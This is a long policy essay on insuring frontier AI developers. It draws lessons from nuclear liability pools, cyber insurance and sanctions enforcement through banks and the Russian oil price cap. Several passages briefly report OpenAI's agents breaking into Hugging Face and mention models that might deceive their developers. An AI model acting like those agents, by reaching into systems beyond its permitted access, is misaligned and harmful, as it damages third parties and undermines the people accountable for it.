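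A company that self-insures pays losses from its own money instead of buying cover. It can do this through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent and can pass some of the risk to outside insurers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored this. A captive may bring tax and regulatory benefits, but CSIS calls it "a balance sheet partition". Unless the captive buys outside cover, the developer has no more money to pay victims than before, and no independent insurer scrutinises its risks.

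Developers also reduce their risk through contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A company that paid $1 million in that period and lost $20 million because of a faulty model would bear at least $19 million itself. The main exception is intellectual property claims, against which OpenAI, Anthropic and others promise to protect customers. Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that some of its promises to cover other parties' losses have no limit, Sellers reports.

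These contracts don't bind people or companies that haven't signed them. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the July break-in. It asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing capacity for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed by early September. A person injured by someone else's use of a model would be in much the same position. No contract would limit their claim, but they would have no guarantee that anyone would pay it.

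Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also said that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). This is an unusually plain statement, even for a risk section, that the company is operating without cover for its worst case.

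Anthropic might not buy full cover even if insurers offered it, because its shareholders gain nothing from insuring damage beyond what the company is worth. That extra cover would benefit the people harmed, who don't choose what Anthropic buys.

A listed developer would probably find directors' and officers' insurance the hardest liability cover to give up. It pays when someone sues a company's leaders personally, and experienced people may refuse to join a board without it. Anthropic's directors face such lawsuits if its prospectus proves false, and Sellers reports that Anthropic warns in the filing of rising costs for this insurance. An insurer covering them has good reason to check whether Anthropic's statements about safety are true, but less reason to care about a danger that Anthropic has honestly disclosed. These policies generally exclude deliberate deception, and W. R. Berkley has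 filed an AI exclusion for them.

### Why a catastrophe is hard to insure

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re set out in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in 2025 and found that it clearly failed three, had significant problems with five and passed one. CSIS lists two of the failures as the size of the largest possible loss and the fact that customers know more about their own risk than insurers do. CSIS identifies the third as the frequency of losses in one passage and their average size in another. Insurers lack good data on both.

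AI losses so far are a poor basis for estimating an average loss. A mistake by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. Neither is much use for estimating the chance that a model will help start an epidemic, which has never happened.

Insurers also struggle to examine the models. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, because it considers general release too dangerous. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers cannot evaluate frontier models because releases are restricted and the best models now pass public tests easily. Keeping a dangerous model from the public may therefore make a developer harder to insure.

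Insurers may overcome the lack of history with time, but it is harder to deal with thousands of customers relying on the same model. To see why, suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a full claim every year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, so it must charge at least $10,000 per policy.

If the claims are independent, there will be between about 70 and 130 of them in almost every year. The insurer would be very safe with $150 million, which is $50 million more than it collects in basic premiums.

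Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use one model, and their 1% risk is the chance that this model fails. The average loss is the same. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion. It needs another $9.9 billion to be sure of paying. If its investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the price of each policy becomes:

$$\$10{,}000 + \frac{0.05 \times \$9.9\text{ billion}}{10{,}000} = \$59{,}500$$

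If claims are independent, the same calculation adds only $250 to the $10,000. The customers face the same risk in both cases, but most would probably not pay six times its expected cost. The insurer could charge less by holding less money, but then it would fail in the year its customers needed it.

Insurers usually pass some of the risk of large disasters to reinsurers, which insure insurers around the world. A Florida hurricane doesn't damage houses in Japan, so a reinsurer can use Japanese premiums to pay claims in Florida. But a fault in a widely used model could cause losses in both places on the same day. Leung and colleagues found no product that covered this combined risk across many policyholders. They expect insurers to respond first with lower limits for losses that start with one AI provider, and see a government guarantee as the last and most difficult step.

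Insuring a single developer avoids the problem of counting thousands of policies, but the harm could still exceed an insurer's capital. An insurer can protect itself by limiting the policy to, say, $300 million, but that would pay for only a thousandth of $300 billion in harm.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more hopeful about insuring ordinary failures of AI agents, and argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry pooled incident data and agreed on standards. It argues that biological attacks, infrastructure collapse and loss of control over AI would need special instruments, such as catastrophe bonds or an insurer jointly owned by developers. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that such an insurer should enforce safety standards and have developers review one another's incidents. Google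 DeepMind would then have a financial reason to care about an accident at OpenAI, but only if both chose to join.

### Could property insurers demand safer models?

Property insurers have the stronger position. The insurer of the Lake Mariner buildings, for example, could require the same independent safety report that the sample loan condition requires. If Anthropic didn't provide one, the insurer could cancel the policy after a notice period. The project company would then breach its promise to keep the site insured, and its lenders could act without having to judge a model's safety.

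A property insurer has little reason to ask a developer for better tests for biological risk. A terrorist who used a model to plan a biological attack would not damage the data centre that trained it, so better tests would leave the claims the insurer expects to pay almost unchanged, whereas better sprinklers reduce those claims and can justify a lower price. An insurer that asked for the tests would also have to spend money on experts and risk losing the business to a competitor as more insurers enter the market.

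Lenders would also object. They want insurance that pays after a fire, and they commonly ask for a clause that protects them even if the owner has broken the terms of the policy. An insurer that refused to pay for a burnt building because a tenant had released an untested model would punish the lenders for something neither they nor the owner controlled. Cancelling the policy would be fairer, but it would leave the lenders with uninsured collateral until someone bought a new policy.

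Model safety and property damage overlap in places. An AI agent that controls a data centre's cooling could overheat the chips, and an intruder trying to steal a model might damage equipment. A property insurer could sensibly ask for limits on that agent and for good locks and network security. Those requests fit its normal work, but it wouldn't learn from them whether the model was safe to release.

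An insurer's other business may give it a better reason to require model testing. Leung and colleagues cite a ranking by the investment bank Evercore ISI that names Chubb, AIG, Zurich, AXA XL and Allianz as the insurers most exposed to AI claims. Large groups like these sell both property and liability insurance. If a fault in Claude led to thousands of claims under policies that don't mention AI, the group that insured Anthropic's data centre might have to pay many of them. It could try to prevent those losses by making property cover depend on model testing.

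An insurer can more easily exclude AI from its liability policies, which removes its exposure to Claude without having to examine Claude or argue with Anthropic's landlord. Each exclusion it adds weakens its reason to use property cover as leverage over Anthropic. That could change if insurers began to sell AI liability cover in the billions, because a fault at one developer would then threaten their capital.

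## When has insurance made a dangerous industry safer, and could it do so for AI?

An insurer has a reason to make AI safer if it has to pay for the damage AI causes, but not if it excludes AI from its policies. Some insurers have worked hard to prevent the losses they cover. The fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. In 1959 American car insurers set up an institute that now rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

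Legal scholars call insurers' efforts to make their customers safer "regulation by insurance." *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the optimistic case that insurers are sometimes better than governments at gathering the information that safety rules depend on. But being insured can make a company less careful, a problem known as moral hazard, and an insurer has to offset that effect before it makes anyone safer.

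### When does cover reduce harm?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares the harm an industry causes when insured with the harm it would have caused uninsured. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring, pricing and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard adds.

Cristian Trout works for AIUC, the AI insurance company that Dattani and Kvist founded. AIUC would probably gain if more developers had to buy insurance. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) states that Trout finished the research before joining the company and that AIUC did not pay for it.

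To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose an uninsured developer causes an average of $100 million of harm a year. It buys cover, takes less care, and the average rises to $130 million. If the insurer's inspections and conditions then prevent $50 million of harm, the average falls to $80 million and the public is safer than before. If they prevent only $20 million, the average is $110 million. The insurer could then truthfully say it had reduced its customer's losses, even though the public would have been safer without the policy.

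The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose objections Trout takes up, doubt that insurers often do more than limit the carelessness that insurance creates. One of their reasons is that if an insurer spends money teaching a customer to prevent accidents, a rival without that expense can offer the customer a lower price.

### Why might a developer take too little care?

An insurer can't make a company more careful if it already takes as much care as it should, so the model also depends on developers taking too little. The best-known reason they might is that they may be judgment-proof, meaning that they couldn't pay the full damages for a disaster. Insurance can help because developers pay part of the cost of a possible disaster each year through the premium.

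Insurance would probably add little to what the richest AI developers can already pay. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that themselves. In 2025 Trout thought a $20 billion bill would bankrupt most AI start-ups, with Anthropic a possible exception. Anthropic has since built up $131 billion in cash. Victims would still bear any damage far above what these companies can pay.

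Competition may be a bigger problem, because a developer that delays a model for extra tests can lose customers to one that doesn't. An insurer that covers both has no stake in which of them wins, so it can require the same tests from each. The insurer has to impose a minimum standard or pay for safety work itself, because a fair premium alone would leave each developer with the same choice between speed and safety as before.

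Developers underinvest in safety research because rivals can copy it. A developer that finds a better test for dangerous abilities pays for all the work but shares the benefit with its rivals, whereas an insurer of the whole industry would save money on every policy. Developers also share a reputation, so public anger after an "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt all of them, but each would rather the others paid to prevent such an accident.

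Young companies also tend to neglect rare disasters, and the developer most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers can't neglect rare disasters so easily. European rules, for example, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

These problems are most serious when an accident hurts strangers. Customers can stop buying a coding tool that deletes their files, so its developer has a reason to fix it even without insurance. But people who die in an epidemic that a model helped start may never have used the model. Trout's review of pollution studies fits this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it did little about frequent small releases and sometimes made them worse.

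Insurers have no financial reason to prevent harm they would never have to pay for. Comments that the Institute for Law & AI published on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue for this reason that insurance probably won't work without liability, though the comments don't represent the institute's views. If courts would not hold a developer liable when a terrorist uses its model, the developer's insurer has no reason to ask for tests of biological risk.

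Even an insurer with a reason to act may not bother. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. It also helps if the insurer specialises in one industry and has few competitors. Trout finds that mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record. Their members pay for one another's accidents and often know how to prevent them.

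### Nuclear power: insurers with engineers

Early on, American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which they couldn't get. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which makes plant owners carry liability cover, limits what they owe and sets the order in which different parties pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, and the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these amounts for July 2025:

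| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | No fixed amount |

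If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the insurance pool would pay $500 million. The owners would split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe about $474 million for an accident at another company's plant, so it has good reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

Money from the second layer may arrive slowly. When the maximum was $131 million per reactor, an owner had to pay at most about $20.5 million of it a year, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2018), so collecting the full amount could have taken seven years.

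American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants and give each site an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings agree fairly well with the NRC's findings and with the industry's private safety index, so they seem to reflect real differences in safety.

A mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited covers damage at the plant itself. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an owner might not be able to pay to make a damaged reactor safe. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover at every site, and only the mutual sells it.

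Nuclear insurers have influence mainly because an owner needs their cover to operate and because they can send in an engineer. A discount on the premium would hardly influence a power company, since liability cover for a site with one reactor cost only about $1.1 million on average in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit.

Insurers may also have understood the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000. With a hundred reactors, that would mean an accident every four years by the insurers' figure and every 200 years by the government's. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But insurers add a margin to their premiums when they are unsure of the risk, so their figure may have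 been closer partly because they were cautious, not because they knew more.

It is hard to say how much of the industry's later improvement came from insurance. Serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers a good deal of the credit. But the NRC also inspects every plant and can shut it down, and plant owners set up their own safety institute after Three Mile Island. Nuclear power is good evidence that insurers can add to a strict regulator's work, but it shows little about what they could do without one.

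### Cyber insurance: why insurers did little for security

Companies have bought insurance against hacking for more than twenty years. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) finds that insurers largely failed to make their customers more secure.

Insurers began with little data, because most hacking victims had no duty to report attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. They then had trouble judging which customers were careful. Most relied on long questionnaires, which could show whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) but might not show whether it was set up properly. More thorough checks risked annoying customers, who could go to a competitor.

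Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry. A company that spent heavily on security might pay the same as a careless one of the same size. Even a discount may be too small to encourage companies to spend more on security. The Geneva Association (2026) gives the example of a company that could save $10,000 on a policy by spending $100,000 on security.

Legal risk made it even harder for insurers to learn which safeguards worked. After a break-in, insurers often supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation. Some of these lawyers did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case an opponent used the record in court. Leaving out this information could reduce what the insurer had to pay, but the insurer then could not learn from it.

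Some evidence suggests that insurance does lead companies to spend more on security. In a survey that the Geneva Association cites, 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In another, 76% had spent more on security to apply for cover. Both surveys came from companies that sell security products, and neither measured whether the spending prevented break-ins. The insurer Allianz also refused to insure an airport that had weak backups and no multi-factor authentication for staff logging in remotely, and a refusal like that is a much stronger incentive than a discount.

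Insurers have also improved. Many now scan their customers' systems for weaknesses all year, and they broadly agree on a few safeguards every customer should have. Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism applies more to the market's first two decades than to the best insurers today. Still, CSIS concludes that the market matured without building the checks that would have let insurers limit their customers' risk as well as price it.

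Even so, cyber insurance was usually profitable. In 2017, when two of the most damaging cyberattacks in history occurred, American cyber insurers' losses came to about $32 for every $100 of premiums. An insurer can make money by charging enough and refusing to cover the worst disasters, so its profits are poor evidence that its customers are safer.

| | Nuclear power | Cyber | Frontier AI in 2026 |
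| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must companies buy cover? | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Who sells it? | One liability pool and one mutual | Many competing insurers | A few specialists |
| Typical size | $500 million for liability | Mostly small limits | Up to $50 million from specialists, and a reported $300 million for OpenAI |
| How do insurers check? | Engineers visit the plant | Questionnaires and, increasingly, scans | Audits and questionnaires, mostly for companies that use AI |
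| Is it clear who pays for harm? | Yes | Often not | Mostly not |

Frontier AI looks much more like cyber risk than like nuclear power. But lawmakers created most of the features in the nuclear column, and they could create them for AI too.

### Three proposals for AI

Trout wants a narrow insurance requirement with high coverage limits. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, wants compulsory liability insurance that covers a developer's operations as a whole. CSIS proposes that the federal government prepare to share losses too large for private insurers.

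| | Trout's narrow mandate | Weil's compulsory insurance | A federal backstop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered? | The few developers at the frontier | Frontier AI developers | Insurers or developers, depending on the design |
| For what? | Named catastrophes, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure | Harm that the developer is liable for and that private insurers could pay for | Catastrophic losses that hit many policyholders at once |
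| Up to what limit? | About $2 billion or more per developer | A minimum that the government would set | $100 billion a year in the US terrorism scheme, one possible model |
| What if no insurer will offer cover? | Developers form a mutual, or the government makes insurers form a pool | The developer would have to change its plans or stop | The government already bears part of the loss, which may persuade insurers to return |

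Trout argues against a broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits. If thousands of companies each had to buy $100 million of cover for every kind of AI accident, insurers would probably compete on price, wait for claims and exclude catastrophes. An insurer with only a few customers and $2 billion at stake on each could study every one closely.

Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through their own captive insurers, which Google and Microsoft already have. A captive can't coordinate safety work between rival developers.

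Weil's proposal mainly responds to plans in which developers would hire private verifiers to certify their safety. A developer can shop around for a lenient verifier, but an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the claims. The proposed policy would run for a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, published a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) or found abilities beyond those already tested. Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

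For damage beyond what insurers can pay, Weil suggests copying the second layer of nuclear coverage, so that every frontier developer pays a share of the damage when any one of them causes a disaster. If five developers split a $50 billion bill equally, each would owe $10 billion. Careful developers would probably object to paying for careless ones, but nuclear plant owners have operated under that arrangement for decades.

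CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop modelled on Price-Anderson and introduce it in stages. Another model is the terrorism insurance scheme that Congress set up in 2002. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Trout notes that large construction projects stalled because their lenders required this cover. A sudden withdrawal of cover can therefore stop construction even when the danger is unrelated to the borrower's behaviour.

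Under the terrorism scheme, an insurer pays losses up to 20% of its relevant yearly premiums, plus 20% of anything above that. The government pays the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $5 billion of claims would pay $1.16 billion, and the government $3.84 billion.

### If no insurer will sell the cover

Trout expects this to happen. Insurers suggested they might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, but probably no one would sell more than about $500 million. The $2 billion requirement is meant to push developers into creating their own insurer.

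A mutual would be the attractive option for developers because it returns any surplus to its members. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies have done in similar programmes. If they failed to agree on one, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool for cover that the ordinary market won't provide. Developers would probably pay more and have less say in it. Insurers are already exempt from much of US federal antitrust law, although a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a rival developer.

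A mutual for frontier AI would have far fewer members than the nuclear scheme has reactors. Five developers could afford to split a $2 billion claim, at $400 million each. The harder problem is that they would own the body that sets their safety standards. Trout points out that no single member would control the board, but this doesn't help if they all want to move quickly.

Negligence law could make this worse, because courts often compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping that usual practice undemanding. Trout recognises this danger and prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless.

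Weil is more willing to accept that a developer may not get cover. If a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, Weil sees the system as working. That is reasonable when an insurer has examined the developer closely and found a serious danger. It is harder to defend when insurers refuse everyone because they don't understand the technology, since safe developers would have to stop too. Trout calls a complete halt for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory".

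### Would the premiums be guesses?

At first, premiums would mostly be guesses, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell cover, and that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of losses. Insurers could charge more when a developer's models are hard to evaluate, which would reward openness.

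Trout adds that insurers can test an AI model cheaply, whereas nobody can deliberately melt down a reactor as a test. But a test is useful only if the model behaves the same way afterwards, and Anthropic has warned investors that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are.

Insurers have handled new dangers much better when they knew they were covering them. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks that month, the price per dollar of terrorism cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

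One way to make insurers examine a risk is to require them to estimate what they would owe after a specific disaster. The US Treasury does this every year for terrorism (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). In its 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion, about fifteen times what the Price-Anderson layers would pay for one accident.

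Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. The terrorism scheme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so the exercise would be worth trying even if the first answers were poor. It would help insurers estimate how much an AI disaster could cost, but not how likely one is.

Even a crude premium might discourage some risk if it rose with the scale of a developer's training and releases, but the amounts look too small to matter much. A premium of 10% on a $2 billion limit would cost Anthropic $200 million a year, a little more than one day's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Halving the premium for good safety work would save it about half a day's revenue.

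An insurer would therefore have to rely on conditions, such as requiring a safeguard before it provides cover. It would need some idea of which safeguards work, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers have one. They would prefer that governments first require companies to report risks and incidents, as California's SB 53 does. Better records would also help insurers later.

### Would a backstop weaken care?

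Government backing could make AI developers and their insurers less careful, because they no longer stand to lose whatever the government promises to pay. The economist Anthony Heyes argues that Price-Anderson has largely removed individual nuclear plant owners' liability for damage outside the plant. The terrorism insurance scheme has a similar weakness. The government can recover its money through surcharges on commercial insurance, but policyholders in general pay these, rather than whoever was careless. Trout cites evidence that the scheme has made American insurers less careful than those in comparable countries.

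Even without an official backstop, the government would probably help the victims of a large enough disaster and might rescue an important developer. If developers expect this, they already have a backstop and pay nothing for it. An official scheme can charge them for the backstop and make them bear part of the loss. The original Price-Anderson scheme relied on government money, which Congress later replaced with payments from reactor owners.

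Frontier developers are rich enough to bear a large first loss. If the government paid only for losses above $20 billion, Anthropic or Alphabet would still have a strong reason to prevent almost any accident with an ordinary commercial cause. The backstop would make developers less careful mainly about the very largest disasters, where bankruptcy already limits what they can lose.

### Harm that no payment can repair

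Trout and Weil both accept that insurance can't compensate for human extinction, and Weil adds that some lesser catastrophes would also be too large to pay for. For comparison, COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. They argue that insurance could still make such events less likely, because many of the same precautions prevent smaller accidents. Weil gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Better containment would have prevented that incident, and it would also help against a much more dangerous system.

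The measures that reduce an insurer's claims only partly overlap with those that prevent a catastrophe. An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount whether an accident causes $2 billion of damage or $2 trillion. It therefore has much more reason to pay for containment, which prevents many ordinary claims, than for research into whether a future model would deceive its developer, if that research matters mainly in a disaster far beyond the policy's limit.

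A judgment-proof developer, meaning one that can't pay the damages it would owe, has the same blind spot. An essay in Noema suggests punitive damages (payments beyond the harm done). Weil would have courts award them after near misses, while the company can still pay. For example, if an incident had a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, a court could add $5 billion to the award.

That would give developers a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. But a court would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen, with even less evidence than an insurer has when it sets a premium. The court would also have to learn of the near miss, and the developer, with five billion at stake, would have a strong reason to hide it.

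## What do sanctions show about enforcing policy through banks and insurers?

Lenders and insurers have little reason of their own to police AI safety, but a government can give them one. The United States has given them reason to enforce its economic sanctions, which forbid dealings with certain people, companies and countries. Large banks employ whole departments to find sanctioned customers, even though they earn nothing by turning those customers away.

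### Why banks comply

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most American sanctions. It publishes a downloadable list of people, companies and ships whose property Americans must freeze. The freeze also covers any company at least half owned by listed parties, so banks have to research who owns their customers.

OFAC applies strict liability, so it can fine a bank for a forbidden payment even if the bank did not know who was behind it. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was about $378,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A single $5 million payment could cost a bank $10 million. OFAC usually settles for less, and it is more lenient with banks that had good controls and reported their own mistakes.

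Banks that deliberately hide sanctioned payments face much heavier penalties. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, partly by leaving their names out of payment messages. It paid almost $9 billion, which wiped out nearly all of its profit for the year. New York's bank regulator also barred parts of the bank from clearing dollar payments through New York for a year.

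The ban on clearing probably frightened other banks as much as the fine did. Most international dollar payments pass through accounts at banks in the United States, and a large bank that loses access to those accounts can't serve exporters, airlines or oil traders. A French bank would still need dollars even if it closed every American branch. Today, a bank that ignored a safety condition on a data centre loan would not face a comparable threat.

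### One payment, step by step

Suppose a machinery dealer in Turkey owes a Brazilian supplier $200,000.

1. The dealer's bank in Istanbul writes a payment message with both companies' names and addresses, their banks and the amount.
2. The Istanbul bank keeps its dollars in an account at a larger bank in New York, known as its correspondent bank, and sends the message there.
3. Software in New York compares every name in the message with OFAC's list. It looks for near matches too, because one Arabic or Russian name can have many English spellings.
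4. If nothing matches, the payment goes through, usually without anyone looking at it.
5. If a name matches, the software holds the payment and an analyst compares addresses, dates of birth and other details. Most alerts turn out to concern someone else with a similar name.
6. If the match is real, the bank freezes the money, or sends it back where the rules forbid the payment but don't require a freeze. It then has ten business days to report to OFAC.

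When Treasury officials wrote the list, they decided whether the dealer or the supplier had done anything wrong. The New York bank, which has never met either of them, doesn't have to make that judgment.

### The lawful customers that banks drop

Large penalties also give banks a reason to avoid people who have broken no rule. As an invented example, suppose a firm that sends migrants' earnings home brings its bank $50,000 of profit a year and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $100,000 a year, so the bank does better by closing the account. If the bank has fifty such customers and can't tell which would bring a penalty, it closes all fifty accounts. Bankers call this de-risking.

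In a 2015 World Bank survey, three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in the correspondent accounts they ran for other banks. In February of that year, Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of firms that carried a large part of the money Somali Americans sent to their families. Charities have had less severe problems. The Charity & Security Network found in 2017 that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had trouble with their banks, mostly slow transfers, higher fees and requests for more documents. Only 6% had lost an account.

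The damage can spread to companies that have nothing to do with sanctions. *Broken Relationships*, by Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, follows exporters in emerging Europe whose local banks lost their correspondent banks. The exporters sold less abroad, made up only part of the loss at home, and ended up with lower revenue and fewer employees.

It is hard to say how much of this de-risking is due to sanctions. Banks seldom explain why they close an account, and rules against money laundering also push them to close accounts. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in de-risking. But both sets of rules make customers less profitable, because checking them costs banks money.

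If lenders faced strict liability for unsafe AI, they would probably keep Anthropic as a customer, because its business would justify the expense of checking it. A university spin-off that wanted a loan to buy 200 chips might find no bank willing to consider it, however carefully it worked.

### An insurance case: the cap on Russian oil

A tanker owner needs protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance, which pays for oil spills, injuries and damage to other people's property. Many ports turn away ships without it. A dozen mutual insurers, the International Group of P&I Clubs, cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, so they looked like a chokepoint for anyone who wanted to restrict Russian oil after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

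The EU planned to forbid its companies to insure, finance or otherwise serve any ship carrying Russian oil. American officials worried that this would work too well. Wolfram (2024), in *Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil*, gives the rule of thumb behind that worry. Russia produced about a tenth of the world's oil, so losing half of its output would remove 5% of world supply. Demand for oil barely responds to price in the short run: a 10% rise in price reduces it by only about 1%. The price would therefore have to rise by roughly:

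$$\frac{5\%}{0.1} = 50\%$$

In December 2022 the G7 countries and their partners made an exception to the ban. Western companies could keep servicing cargoes of Russian crude as long as Russia received no more than $60 a barrel. Wachtmeister, Gars and Spiro (2022) had modelled such a forced discount in *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* and found that it would move income from Russia to the countries buying its oil, unless Russia refused to sell.

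Enforcing the cap required knowing the oil's sale price, which insurers don't normally see. US guidance therefore set different requirements for companies depending on how directly they were involved in the sale. An oil trader had to keep the invoices. A broker or a bank financing the cargo had to ask for the price where it could, and otherwise obtain an attestation, a signed promise that the oil had sold at or below the cap. An insurer could rely on an attestation from the shipowner it insured, who often had to get one from the company hiring the ship. If the attestation was false, an insurer that had acted in good faith and kept its records would not be punished.

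At first, one attestation could cover a whole year's policy. From December 2023, the coalition wanted one for every cargo, within 30 days of loading. A trader could still sell oil worth $75 for $60 and add $15 to the shipping bill, and the insurer's records would show a sale within the cap. The insurers told a British parliamentary inquiry that the cap was "unenforceable". Wolfram took this to mean that they resented having to make risky judgments about something they had little information on.

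### Did the cap cost Russia money?

*The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap* (Kilian, Rapson and Schipper, 2024) is the study most sceptical of the cap's effect on prices. By March 2023, Russia's main export crude was selling at a discount to world prices that was $32 a barrel larger than in January 2022. Kilian and colleagues attribute nearly half of that increase to the cost of shipping oil to India instead of Europe, and the other $17 to the bargaining power India gained once European buyers left, which leaves almost none to attribute to the cap. They do credit the cap with keeping Russian oil on the market and making Russia spend money on tankers.

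Wolfram, who worked on the cap at the US Treasury, replied that it could reduce Russia's income even when the price was far from $60. Shipping companies and insurers charge more to handle Russian oil when they fear a penalty, so buyers pay Russia less for it. One estimate put this extra charge at $7 to $9 a barrel in April 2024. Wolfram also notes that the discount on Russian oil widened when governments introduced the cap, and again when they enforced it more strictly.

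The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they focus on different periods. In early 2023 Russia's main crude was selling below $60 anyway, so it would be surprising if the cap had lowered the price much further. Wolfram's risk charge is more convincing from late 2023, when the price had risen above the cap and the US had begun to punish violations. But a wider discount at the time of a crackdown is suggestive evidence at best, and Wolfram, who had helped to build the policy, was defending it. The two accounts also compare the cap with different alternatives. Kilian and colleagues ask what it added to an embargo, while Wolfram objects that nobody proposed an embargo without a ban on services.

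### Ships that don't need London

In response, Russia stopped using Western services and assembled a "shadow fleet" of tankers, many of them old, with owners and insurers outside the countries that enforce the cap. Wolfram puts the fleet's cost at nearly $8 billion and says it more than doubled in size in the cap's first year. Governments didn't ban the sale of used tankers to Russia, though Wolfram thinks a ban would have been straightforward.

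By October 2026, shadow tankers under sanctions carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil, according to Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*. Ships with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried another 37%. Nearly four years after the cap began, more than a third of the oil still depended on the services the cap was meant to control, but Russia can now get most of its oil to market without them.

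The cap is also no longer uniform, because the EU and Britain began to lower theirs in 2025 without the United States. Britain cut its cap from $47.60 to $44.10 a barrel at the end of January 2026, according to Akin's *New Updates for 16-Jan-2026* (2026), and the EU's cap is the same. In July the EU froze that figure for a year. Its formula, which sets the cap 15% below the average market price, would have raised it by more than $10, according to S&P Global's *EU loosens third-country Russian LNG ban, extends oil price cap in sanctions* (2026). That implies an average price of about $64 or more, so a seller who obeyed the cap would have given up around $20 a barrel, which is a strong incentive to falsify an attestation or hire a shadow tanker.

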